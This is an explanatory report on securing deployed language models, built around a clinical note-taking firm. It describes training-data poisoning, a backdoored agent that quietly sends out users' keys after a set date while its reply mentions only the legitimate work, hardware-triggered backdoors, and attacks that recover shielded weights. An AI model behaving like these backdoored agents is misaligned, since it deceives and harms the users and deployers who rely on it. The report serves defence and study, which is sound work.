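Some developers have modified finished models to try to make their safeguards survive retraining. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues found that small changes to the retraining procedure could defeat such safeguards, and that earlier tests had made them look more durable than they were.

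Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as much as existing safeguards added after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use the missing information when somebody supplied it in the prompt.

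Like the rating on a safe, that result shows how much effort the safeguard resisted, but not that more retraining would fail. Filtering also suits only some policies. It can keep a model ignorant of a subject, but the firm's drafting model needs to know about drugs to write notes, so filtering could not enforce a rule that the model must never recommend a dose.

### Skipping a check

Attackers often find it easier to change the program around a model than to attack the model itself. Suppose the firm adds face recognition to its app so that only the registered doctor can dictate notes. The app runs the check on the phone and sends the word "verified" to the firm's server. Someone who controls the phone can make the app send the same message without running the check.

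Sun and colleagues found that 872 of their 1,468 apps used an on-device model for liveness detection, which checks that the camera is looking at a live person and not, say, a photograph. More than 100 apps used on-device models in banking or lending. They found no such security checks among the apps that used remote models. Developers were therefore using hardware that an attacker could control to run the checks an attacker would most want to defeat.

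An attacker can also alter the data before it reaches the model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a 2023 attack that changed how apps prepared images for their models. It succeeded in 81.56% of 320 apps. Because the attack required no knowledge of the models, protecting their weights would not have stopped it.

### Most defences address theft

Tsiatsikas and colleagues collected 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences for models that run on devices. They sorted the papers by the main type of attack each one addressed:

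| Type of attack | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing the model | 4 | 27 |
| Finding inputs that cause errors | 6 | 0 |
| Exposing personal data | 2 | 10 |
| Tampering with the model or its results | 2 | 3 |
| Physical attacks, including side channels | 2 | 3 |
| Draining the battery or disrupting the service | 1 | 0 |

The zeros are partly due to the researchers searching one database for papers specifically about running models on devices, which would have missed general methods for making models harder to fool. Even so, a deployer who wants a defence tested on phones will find much more work on theft than on false results. This emphasis suits a company that sells models, but a clinic probably cares more about whether the transcript is right.

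### Hiding the weights with a small enclave

A phone's enclave could in theory prevent the phone's owner from accessing the model. *TZ-LLM*, a 2025 design, protects language models with TrustZone, the enclave technology in the Arm processors that most phones use. *TZ-LLM* argues that this is needed because users can jailbreak their phones and encrypting model files still leaves unencrypted weights in memory.

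However, enclaves have limited memory. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, put the memory typically available to TrustZone at 16 to 64 megabytes. A single matrix in Meta's LLaMA-3 8B takes about 224 megabytes in the number format that their calculations require. Enclaves on phones also have much less computing power than the graphics processor.

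Partial shielding is a compromise that keeps the weights outside the enclave in disguised form, where the fast, unprotected processor multiplies with them. The enclave does only the lighter calculations and keeps the secret needed to make the disguised weights work. One such scheme, TransLinkGuard, disguises each weight matrix with a secret shuffling of its rows and columns.

Here is a simplified example with two input numbers:

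a = (2, 5), W = [1 2; 3 4], aW = (17, 24)

The phone stores W with its rows swapped, as [3 4; 1 2]. The enclave therefore has to swap the inputs too. If it sent (5, 2) to the graphics processor, someone who knew that the original input was (2, 5) would see how the rows had been shuffled. The enclave hides this by adding random noise, here m = (10, 4):

1. The enclave adds the noise to the input, which gives (12, 9), and swaps the order to get (9, 12).
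2. The graphics processor multiplies (9, 12) by the stored matrix and returns (39, 60).
3. The enclave subtracts the effect of the noise, mW = (22, 36), and gets the right answer, (17, 24).

Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime. If the enclave draws completely new noise each time, the numbers it sends look random and reveal nothing about the shuffling.

The problem with step 3 is that the enclave needs mW to remove the noise, and calculating mW takes as much work as calculating aW, the multiplication it was meant to offload. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in schemes that add noise to the weights instead. Completely random noise gives strong security, but removing it takes as much computation as the original multiplication, so using the graphics processor doesn't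 reduce the enclave's work.

Saini and colleagues measured response time on a server with an Intel enclave and an Nvidia A100 processor. With new noise each time, LLaMA-3 8B took 187 seconds to produce its first token after a 128-token prompt. A shortcut that reuses precomputed noise cut this to 3.61 seconds.

### How reused noise reveals the secret

The shortcut is to prepare a few noise vectors in advance and store the effect of each. For every new input, the enclave mixes the stored vectors in random proportions. Mixing the stored effects in the same proportions gives the effect of the new mixture with very little computation. Storing ten vectors reduces the memory needed for each layer of LLaMA-3 8B from about 224 megabytes to 0.7.

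The mixtures look random but have a fixed structure. Suppose the enclave stores only one noise vector, (3, 1). Every mask is then a multiple of it, such as (6, 2) or (30, 10), and the first number is always three times the second. If the input is (2, 5), the graphics processor sees (2 + 3c, 5 + c), where c is a number it does not know. But subtracting three times the second entry from the first gives

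(2 + 3c) − 3(5 + c) = −13

whatever c is. The noise has disappeared, and what remains depends only on the input.

With ten stored vectors and 14,336 entries, as in LLaMA-3 8B, the noise cancels in 14,326 independent combinations. The attacker first records enough masked outputs to identify these combinations, then sends chosen inputs through the enclave and sees where each entry ends up. This reveals the secret shuffling and therefore the weights.

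Saini and colleagues tested the attack on simulations of a shielded layer from each of four models, with ten stored noise vectors:

| Model | Time to recover one layer's secret |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 100.7 minutes |

LLaMA-3 8B has 32 layers, so at this speed the attack would take a little over three hours for the whole model. The rebuilt model scored the same as the original on a test of school mathematics, and it ran about 13 times faster than the shielded version because it no longer needed the enclave. The attack always succeeded once the researchers had observed as many independent noise samples as there were stored vectors. Storing more vectors only made the attack take longer. The attacker needed more samples when a random subset of the vectors was used each time, but the attack still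 worked.

The researchers tested their own versions of the protocols, not commercial products. The version of TransLinkGuard that they broke used precomputed noise, which they argue any such system would need to run a large model at a useful speed. They gave the attacker full control of everything outside the enclave, which is realistic for someone attacking their own phone, but the attack does not require a flaw in the enclave.

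Reused secrets also undermine checks on the graphics processor's work. Two systems, Soter and TSQP, mix test inputs whose answers are known with the real ones. Soter builds its tests from ten stored vectors, so an attacker can learn to recognise the tests, answer them correctly and falsify the other results. Freivalds' check avoids this because it uses new random numbers each time.

Zhou, Li and colleagues found another weakness in several partial shielding schemes. These schemes disguise a weight matrix by shuffling its columns, rescaling them or adding noise with a simple structure. If the owner made the model by fine-tuning a public one, the disguised columns still resemble the public model's columns. An attacker can use this resemblance to undo much of the disguise, then correct the remaining errors by training on a small amount of data. The researchers tested the attack on two small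 Qwen language models, the older language model BERT and an image model, and it produced close copies of models protected by earlier schemes.

They also propose a stronger disguise, which on average reduced the stolen copy's accuracy to that of a copy built without access to the weights. But they tested it only against their existing attack, and do not claim that it would survive an attack designed for it. Since no general method of hiding a program's code can exist, each scheme needs its own security argument, and only an early test supports this one.

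### What a deployer can still do

The note-taking firm is safest if it assumes the speech model will become public. Anything more valuable should stay off the phone, including the fine-tuned drafting model, passwords for the reseller's service and any list of rules that works only if users cannot read it. Keeping the drafting model on a server protects its weights from doctors and thieves, but gives up some privacy because the transcript has to leave the phone.

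The firm's server should treat whatever a phone sends as unverified input. A transcript may not have come from the speech model, and there may have been no consultation at all. The server should therefore make its own check before it lets anyone open a patient's record. Repeating the transcription on a server would catch some false transcripts, but the firm would have to collect the audio that the phone was meant to keep private. For most notes, it is more practical to have the doctor read and approve the text, though this does not protect against a dishonest doctor.

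Device attestation can make false reports harder to submit. The phone's hardware or operating system signs a statement about the device and the app, and the server checks it before accepting data. Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity work this way. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a 2025 design for very small devices that uses separate signed statements about the device and the model it has loaded.

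Even a valid statement does not verify what the microphone heard, because someone can play a recording to a genuine phone running the genuine app. Agyemang and colleagues changed a model's weights on a running system whose files Apple checks only at start-up, and a signed statement based on that check would not reveal the change. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that TrustZone does not encrypt the phone's main memory, so a user with the right equipment may be able to read what the enclave stores there through a physical attack.

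The firm can also limit how much an attacker gains from one phone. Each phone should have its own credentials that the firm can cancel and that open only the records of that doctor's patients. No phone should hold a key that works for the whole service. These limits do not protect against errors in the speech model, because every phone has the same model. For those errors, the firm needs a way to replace the model quickly and to stop accepting transcripts from old versions.

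### Microsoft's guidance for customer-owned machines

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) gives similar advice for AI systems that run on a customer's own equipment, such as machines in hospitals, factories and shops. It recommends that a verifier check two things before it releases weights, keys or data to a machine: that the machine is running approved software, and that the model and its supporting files came from a trusted source. Attestation can establish the first. The second requires provenance, a signed record of where each file came from and how it was built. The guidance requires both kinds of evidence because an approved machine can load a poisoned model, and a compromised machine can run a sound one.

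Microsoft's guidance makes approval temporary and requires fresh evidence to renew it, because a machine can change after it passes a check. This would address part of the problem Agyemang and colleagues found if the new evidence covered the model's files as well as the operating system. Machines that work offline need to verify and enforce the rules locally. If the hardware cannot protect the data or provide acceptable evidence, Microsoft advises postponing the operation or checking again.

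The guidance also recommends a mediator, an ordinary program outside the model that checks each action the model proposes against a fixed list and releases the necessary credentials only if the action is permitted. In the clinic, the drafting model might propose adding a note to a patient's record, but the mediator would block any request to export a hundred records. Microsoft acknowledges that a permitted action can still be harmful and asks for independent approval of serious or irreversible ones. Retraining the model may remove refusals built into its weights, but it does not change the mediator's rules. The mediator works only if it runs where the attacker cannot change it, so for the firm's app it belongs on the server.

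This advice is sound for a hospital protecting its own machines from intruders, but weaker for a model's owner who wants protection from the hospital. Microsoft includes publishers protecting their models among those who can rely on the evidence, but it relies on "physical controls" to stop attacks that attestation misses, and the hospital operates those controls. A hospital that wanted the weights could attach an interposer of the kind that defeated Intel's and AMD's enclaves.

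The guidance also gives no test results or estimate of the effort an attacker would need to defeat the measures. It refers to each platform's "documented threat model", so a deployer must read the manufacturer's documents to learn which attacks the platform protects against. Many phones cannot meet the guidance's conditions for releasing valuable weights, because their enclaves do not extend to the processors that run the model. Under Microsoft's rule, the deployer should then keep those weights on a machine that meets the conditions.

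## What can be assured about training data and models supplied by others

The note-taking firm has never seen the data its two models were trained on. Much of the text used to train a large language model comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker who gets suitable pages into that text may be able to plant a backdoor in the model without compromising the firm, its hosts or the company that trained the model.

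### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change what a model learns. Researchers used to measure the amount of poisoned material as a share of the training data, which made large models look hard to attack. For example, an attacker who needs to poison 0.1% of a 260-billion-token corpus has to supply 260 million tokens.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the share of training data that is poisoned (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently.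 They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of clean text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was for the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Writing gibberish does little harm, but researchers can measure it without further training. They used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger means the text has visibly degraded.

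With 250 documents, models of every size showed a rise of more than 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not noticeably weaken the poison's effect. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution by clean text.

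They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They got similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

Getting 250 documents into a training set looks feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open training set. Zhou and colleagues mention in their survey that attackers can also buy expired web domains still listed in a dataset's index and put new content at the old addresses.

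### Other behaviours and later training

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, measured at the end of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. Companies then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive this further training. In a smaller experiment, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had too few cases to explain why.

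*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the largest model in the study was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) provides a more direct test by studying backdoors in agents, which are models that take actions with software tools. After pretraining, the models went through fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between pairs of answers, and then reinforcement learning.

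With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the attack worked on only 0.2% of prompts right after pretraining, but on 22.5% after fine-tuning and 20.0% after the last training stage. The first figure is probably low because a model fresh from pretraining can hardly act as an agent. A buyer who tested only the pretrained model would have missed the backdoor. With 0.01% of the text poisoned or less, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the last stage. Backdoors that cause harmful actions therefore seem to need much more poisoned text than those that cause gibberish, although each result at the lower rates comes from a single training run.

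Other results on whether poisoning survives later training are mixed. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites earlier work in which pretraining poison at rates between 0.01% and 0.1% survived later training. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, which found that backdoors persist more often in large models, though those researchers did not plant their backdoors during pretraining. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the refusal examples used in fine-tuning made the attack succeed on over 90% of prompts with the trigger. In the paper's test with 0.5% poison, the backdoor stopped working after further training on clean preference data.

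Later training may therefore remove a simple backdoor from the firm's drafting model, but the firm cannot count on it. The attacker might also have poisoned the data used for that later training.

### Model files that run code

A downloaded model file can also compromise the computer that loads it. Many developers save models with pickle, a Python format that can store instructions as well as numbers. Loading a pickle file can run any code its author put in it.

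Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) looked for such files on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, in *Models Are Codes*. Their scanner extracts the code that would run when a file is loaded and traces what that code would do with data. It ran for more than three months at Ant Group, a financial technology company, monitoring a copy of the library with over 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets. It found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset-loading scripts. Some opened a connection that let an attacker control the computer, and others stole browser passwords or collected information about the system.

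That is about one malicious model in 7,700. The scanner counts only what it recognises, so the true number in 2024 may have been higher. The overall rate is also a poor guide to the risk of any particular download. Zhao and colleagues describe how attackers could use leaked passwords to upload files from a respected account, or register a name that a well-known organisation has abandoned.

This problem has a good technical solution. Zhao and colleagues compared 15 file formats:

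| Can loading the file run hidden code? | Formats |
|---|---|
| Yes | pickle and four similar Python formats |
| In some cases, through custom components | SavedModel, Checkpoint, TFLite, HDF5 |
| No known way | GGUF, ONNX, JSON, MsgPack, Safetensors, NPY/NPZ |

The note-taking firm can accept only formats from the last row and open anything else on an isolated machine. A safe format protects the computer, but the weights can still contain a backdoor.

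*SilentCall* (2026) shows how such a backdoor could work in an agent. The researchers fine-tuned a model to behave correctly until the computer's date reaches a chosen year. After that, whenever the model makes a legitimate request to a tool, it adds a second request that sends out the user's passwords or keys, and its reply mentions only the legitimate work. By then the user may have stopped reviewing the agent's requests, because its results have always been right. A tester who thought to set the clock forward could find this particular trigger.

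### The same weights on different chips

In November 2026 the security company CertiK showed a trigger that lies in the hardware running the model rather than in the input. *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes typing the greeting "hello Mr Andersen" into Codex, a coding agent that had permission to run commands. When the model behind Codex ran on a Mac, Calculator opened. When it ran on an Nvidia A100, the agent replied politely and did nothing else. The weight files on the two machines had identical hashes, and the model contained no check of the device's name.

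The cause was a difference in arithmetic. In the 16-bit number format of these weights, nonzero values closer to zero than 2⁻¹²⁶ are called subnormals. CertiK doubled 4,096 values of ±2⁻¹³⁰ on both machines. The A100 returned the correct answer, ±2⁻¹²⁹, every time, and the Mac returned zero every time.

Numbers this small would normally have no visible effect. CertiK traced them through the neurons of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model, and looked for a way to give them one. It taught a model to request a tool, then used the A100 to train a "gate" inside the model to suppress the request. On the Mac, the gate did not suppress it. The two machines also ran different software for the calculations, and CertiK does not say exactly which step turned the values to zero, so the trigger is the combination of chip and software.

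The academic paper *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) had reported a similar effect for image classifiers in January. It used only Nvidia processors, which differ less from one another than from a Mac. Even these add up numbers in different orders, so their rounding differs. The squares of 10,000 copies of 0.01 should add up to exactly 1, but an A100 gave 0.99999994 and the newer H100 gave 0.99999905.

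Their attack makes one chosen picture get different labels on different chips:

1. The attacker adjusts the weights until the model is almost undecided between two labels for that picture, while keeping its other answers nearly the same.
2. The attacker makes 256 slightly different copies of the model, half by reordering weights in a way that should not affect the result, and half by flipping five bits.
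3. If one of the copies gives different labels on the two chips, the attacker keeps it. Otherwise the attacker repeats the process.

The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on almost every pair of set-ups. The exception was one network on two versions of the same chip, which produced identical numbers. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. The attack could also make a single type of chip respond differently from all the others, succeeding 64% to 99% of the time. However, each backdoor works only for pictures chosen in advance, and the attack became ineffective with more than about four of them.

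These backdoors are also fragile. A single step of fine-tuning on clean data left 6% of them working in one type of network and fewer than 1% in the other two. Running the model at lower precision left 10% to 25% working. Möller and colleagues recommend fine-tuning before deployment, which the firm already does with its drafting model. Their result does not show that fine-tuning would also remove CertiK's backdoor, which works differently.

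A test on one machine therefore may not hold on another, even when both load the same file. If a reseller chooses the host, a firm might test its model thoroughly on one host's A100 processors, and the reseller might then send a transcript to different chips. Attestation would not reveal the problem, because every host would be running the approved weights. Möller and colleagues also cite backdoors that appear only after quantization, or after a compiler has optimised the model to run faster. The firm should limit the reseller to combinations of chip, software and number format that it has tested, and test again when a host changes any of them.

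### Backdoor scanners

Some backdoors provably escape every efficient test, but several groups have built scanners for more ordinary ones, with mixed results.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) starts from a model the user already trusts and examines an update to it. Software summarises the change in the weights on one page, and a language model reads the page and reports anything suspicious. In the tests, the backdoor was a hidden rule that replaced one internet host with another. The language model caught 40 of 47 backdoored updates and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. When the researchers removed the rows of the page that showed the rule, it caught none, so it had been relying on that evidence. But when its instructions described the replacement as intended, it flagged only 1 of the 47. An attacker who can write the description that comes with an update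 could exploit this.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that can work without a trusted original. In a first trial, it identified all three backdoored models but also marked all five clean ones as suspicious. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) checks whether the meaning of a running model's answers drifts from a baseline. It reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms, but it tested only one backdoored model and calls for tests on more models and other kinds of backdoor.

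| Scanner | What it examines | Backdoored models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* | Change from a trusted original | Caught 40 of 47 | Flagged 7 of 320 |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | One model, with or without an original | Caught 3 of 3 | Called 5 of 5 suspicious |
| *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* | Answers of a running model | 92.5% accuracy overall, one model | No false alarms |

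Even a scanner with the best-documented of these error rates would raise mostly false alarms in a large library where backdoors are rare. If 10 of 10,000 updates contained a backdoor, a scanner that catches 85% of backdoors and wrongly flags 2.2% of clean updates would find eight or nine of the ten, but it would also flag about 220 clean updates. Only about one alarm in 27 would be real. A firm that checks only two models a year, however, can investigate every alarm.

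A public puzzle set by the trading company Jane Street gives some idea of how hard it can be to find a backdoor. Jane Street planted backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters, and gave participants the complete weights and access to the models' internal activity. Unlike a buyer, the participants also knew that the backdoors were there. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by the participant zxsimon, lists automated random prompting among the approaches that did not quite work.

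### Limiting the damage with a vote

A deployer that controls the training can limit what poisoned examples do without finding them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proved this for classifiers, models that choose one label from a fixed list. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the training examples into k separate parts, using a rule that depends only on the content of each example.
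2. Train one model on each part.
3. Let the k models vote on every input, and return the label with the most votes.

Adding or removing one example changes only one part, so it can change only one model's vote. Suppose 250 models vote and the winning label leads the runner-up by 150 to 60. In the worst case, each poisoned example moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. After 45 such changes, both labels have 105 votes.

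A tie needs a fixed rule. Levine and Feizi number the labels and let the smaller number win. The answer is therefore safe against

r = ⌊(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2⌋

insertions or deletions, where the brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if the runner-up has the smaller number and 0 if it does not. In the example, r is 45 if the winner has the smaller number and 44 if the runner-up does. Altering an example counts as removing one and adding another, because the altered version may land in a different part. The guarantee therefore covers only 22 alterations.

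The proof holds regardless of what the poisoned examples contain or how clever the attacker is. It also holds when the data is already poisoned. If the attacker made at most r changes, a vote on the clean data would have given the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the method also covers inputs with a backdoor trigger, as long as the trigger would not work without poisoned training data.

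Each model sees only a small part of the data, which reduces accuracy. The guarantee is only that the answer would stay the same, so a guaranteed answer can still be wrong. On MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, the answers for at least half of the test pictures were guaranteed not to change under more than 500 insertions or deletions in the training data. On the harder CIFAR-10 pictures, the figure was nine.

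### Voting on text

For years this method was not extended to models that generate text. If the models vote on whole replies, hardly any two will agree, since there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible 100-token replies from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. If they vote on one token at a time, the guarantee for each token assumes that the earlier tokens are unchanged. An attacker who changes the first token changes what every model reads before it votes on the second.

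In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extend the method to text. They calculate the guarantee at each token position and take the smallest, because a run of tokens is only as safe as its weakest token. They also distinguish whether poison could change the reply at all from whether it could produce a particular harmful reply.

For example, suppose twenty models vote on the next word in some cleaning instructions, giving 10 votes to "water", 7 to "soap" and 3 to "ammonia". An attacker can change the answer by moving two votes from "water" to "soap", but making "ammonia" win outright takes five, for instance four from "water" and one from "soap". If only "ammonia" would be dangerous, the relevant guarantee is the stronger one, that "ammonia" will not win outright.

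Their largest test was on an agent that chooses which tool to call. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an attacker would need to poison at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the total, to cause a different valid tool call. The models' vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running all 500 models one after another on one processor took 150 seconds per request. A single model took 0.3 seconds, and enough processors in parallel could match that.

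Guarantees for ordinary text were weaker. With 20 models trained on people's preferences between answers, the basic vote guaranteed only about the first six tokens of a reply against one poisoned example, and less than one token, on average, against nine. Voting performed better than these worst-case guarantees against a real attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, cutting the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7% in the most severe case.

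These guarantees cover only the fine-tuning and preference data. All 500 models in the tool test started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining could be in every one of them, and they might all vote for the attacker's answer. To cover pretraining, a developer would have to divide that data as well. If the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model were split into 500 parts, each would have 520 million tokens. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, which is too small to draft a clinical note.

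The firm could use voting to protect its own fine-tuning from, for instance, a clinic that submits manipulated notes. Running 50 models would take roughly 50 times as much computation per note as running one, and the firm would have to settle each word by vote before the models generated the next. This may be practical for a few critical fields, such as a drug's dose, but not for a whole note.

### Records of how a model was trained

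A developer can also supply evidence about how it made the model. Four kinds of evidence differ in what a customer can check:

| Evidence | What the customer can verify | What the customer must trust | What it shows about the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed provenance record | Who made the statement, and that nobody has changed it or the file since | The signer's honesty and care with its key | Only what the signer says |
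| Proof-of-learning | That sampled training steps can be repeated | That nobody can forge steps cheaply | That it could have produced the model |
| Training Witnesses | That training followed the declared steps, with high probability | A recording program on the trainer's machine | Which data the trainer used |
| AFTUNE | That a provider fine-tuned as agreed, with high probability | Enclaves and the original model | That the provider used the customer's data |

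Even if every record is accurate and every check passes, the training data may be bad. This can happen when a developer openly trains on a web corpus that contains 250 poisoned pages.

A signed provenance record is the easiest form of assurance to produce. It connects a file to a named organisation, which would expose a crude substitution. But a company that was deceived about its data will sign a false statement in good faith, and an attacker who steals the signing key can sign anything.

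Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which examples it used between them. A verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training and compares the results. In 2022, Zhang, Liu and colleagues showed how to forge such a record for an existing model. They searched for slightly altered examples that seem to lead from one set of saved weights to the next, much as other attackers search for an input that fools a model. This took far less computation than honest training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) also describes proof-of-learning as impractical at scale because the trainer has to save so many updates.

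Their own system records a short fingerprint in place of the full weights. For each training step, the recording program

1. stores fingerprints of the weights, the data and the other settings before the step;
2. stores fingerprints of the new weights and settings after it;
3. hashes these records to get a random number, which decides whether to repeat the step;
4. if so, repeats it from the saved starting point and compares the results;
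5. signs the record and links it to the previous one.

The trainer has to commit to the result of a step before learning whether the program will check it. The tests repeated 1% of steps. At that rate, if a trainer slipped 250 undeclared documents into 250 different steps, there would be about an 8% chance that none of those steps was checked. Putting all the documents into one step would make them much harder to catch, but Souly and colleagues found that poisoned documents are less effective when packed tightly together, so the attacker would need more of them.

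If the training data is open to inspection, the record can also show that a particular text was not used, which statistical methods cannot establish reliably. With recording, training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. This overhead is small enough for real use, but this was the largest model tested, and commercial models are far larger.

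The weak point is the recording program, because it runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma protect it by scrambling its code, and assume that the trainer cannot forge, extract or alter it. They have no general method of hiding code to rely on, so this assumption depends on how hard one particular program is to break. Their design also allows a cryptographic proof instead of scrambled code, but they chose scrambled code because it is faster.

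AFTUNE, presented in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), covers a narrower case, in which a customer pays a provider to fine-tune a model whose weights the customer may not see. It divides the work into blocks, for example four layers of the model over three training steps. The provider saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends the customer hashes of them. Afterwards the customer chooses blocks at random, and an enclave on the provider's side repeats their calculations.

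This avoids fitting a large model into an enclave, since each block is small. But Jin and colleagues exclude attacks on enclaves from their threat model, even though they treat the provider as the possible attacker. A provider could attach an interposer to its own server and forge the result of every check. The enclave also has to accept small rounding differences between machines, and a backdoor of the kind Möller and colleagues built might fit within that allowance. The customer must also trust the original model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining would pass the checks.

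The note-taking firm is in a better position than AFTUNE's typical customer because its drafting model is open-weight. If the firm pays a host to fine-tune the model, it can ask for the saved numbers and rerun some of the blocks on its own computer, without relying on the host's enclave. It can also have people read its fine-tuning examples.

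## What customers can detect from outside a hosted service

Checking a host's fine-tuning requires the host to save its intermediate numbers and hand them over. Ordinary hosting gives the customer much less. The note-taking firm sends a transcript and gets back a draft note and, later, a bill. With these, the firm can test fairly well which model wrote the note, but it will have a much harder time checking the bill or finding out who else read the transcript.

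### What the host has to deliver

Zhou and colleagues use the term "service integrity" to mean that a host delivers what the customer paid for. Its two main conditions are that the host's replies stay within an agreed distance ε of the contracted model's replies and that the bill matches the number of tokens actually used.

The first condition covers everything the model generates, including the hidden reasoning tokens that some models write before they answer, which the host bills for but does not show. A host can therefore break this condition by running a cheaper model, by rounding the weights so coarsely that the replies shift by more than ε, or by making the model produce needless hidden reasoning. It can break the second condition by misreporting the token count.

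Zhou and colleagues compared their security goals with seven groups of standards and regulations, including the EU's AI Act. None of these requires hosts to let customers verify which model processed a request or how many tokens it used, so customers have to arrange any such check themselves.

### Comparing two sets of replies

One reply reveals little, because a good model sometimes writes a bad note and a cheap one often writes a good note. A larger set reveals more. Model equality testing, a method developed by Gao and colleagues, checks whether two sets of replies could have come from the same model. In the survey's collection, it is the only defence of service integrity that a customer can run alone. A test of this kind works as follows:

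1. The customer chooses some prompts and runs the contracted model on its own machine, several times per prompt, with the same settings as the host.
2. It sends the same prompts to the host the same number of times.
3. It calculates how much the two sets of replies differ.
4. It mixes the two sets, splits them at random and repeats the calculation many times. This shows how large a difference chance alone would produce.
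5. If the real difference is larger than, say, 95% of the random ones, the customer concludes that the host's replies do not match the contracted model's.

For step 3, Gao and colleagues used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. Let a and a′ be two replies from the customer's own copy, let b and b′ be two replies from the host to the same prompt, and let k measure how similar two replies are. Then

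MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

where E means the average over many replies. If both sets have the same distribution, a reply from the host is as similar to the customer's replies as those are to each other, and the result is zero.

Suppose the prompt asks for one word describing how severe a condition is, and k is 1 when two replies are the same word and 0 when they differ. The customer's copy answers "mild" 70% of the time and "moderate" 30% of the time, while the host's model gives each answer half the time. Two replies from the customer's copy agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), two from the host agree 50% of the time, and one of each also agrees 50% of the time. The result is

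0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08

Ten replies from each side are too few to detect this difference, since splits of 7 to 3 and 5 to 5 could easily come from the same model, so the customer has to combine evidence from many prompts. Long replies rarely match word for word, so k also has to score partial matches, for example by counting the positions where two replies have the same character.

With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% over a range of distortions, meaning it caught a typical distortion about three times in four. Two independent tests with this power, each using new replies, would both miss the same change only about 5% of the time, but false alarms would be about twice as common.

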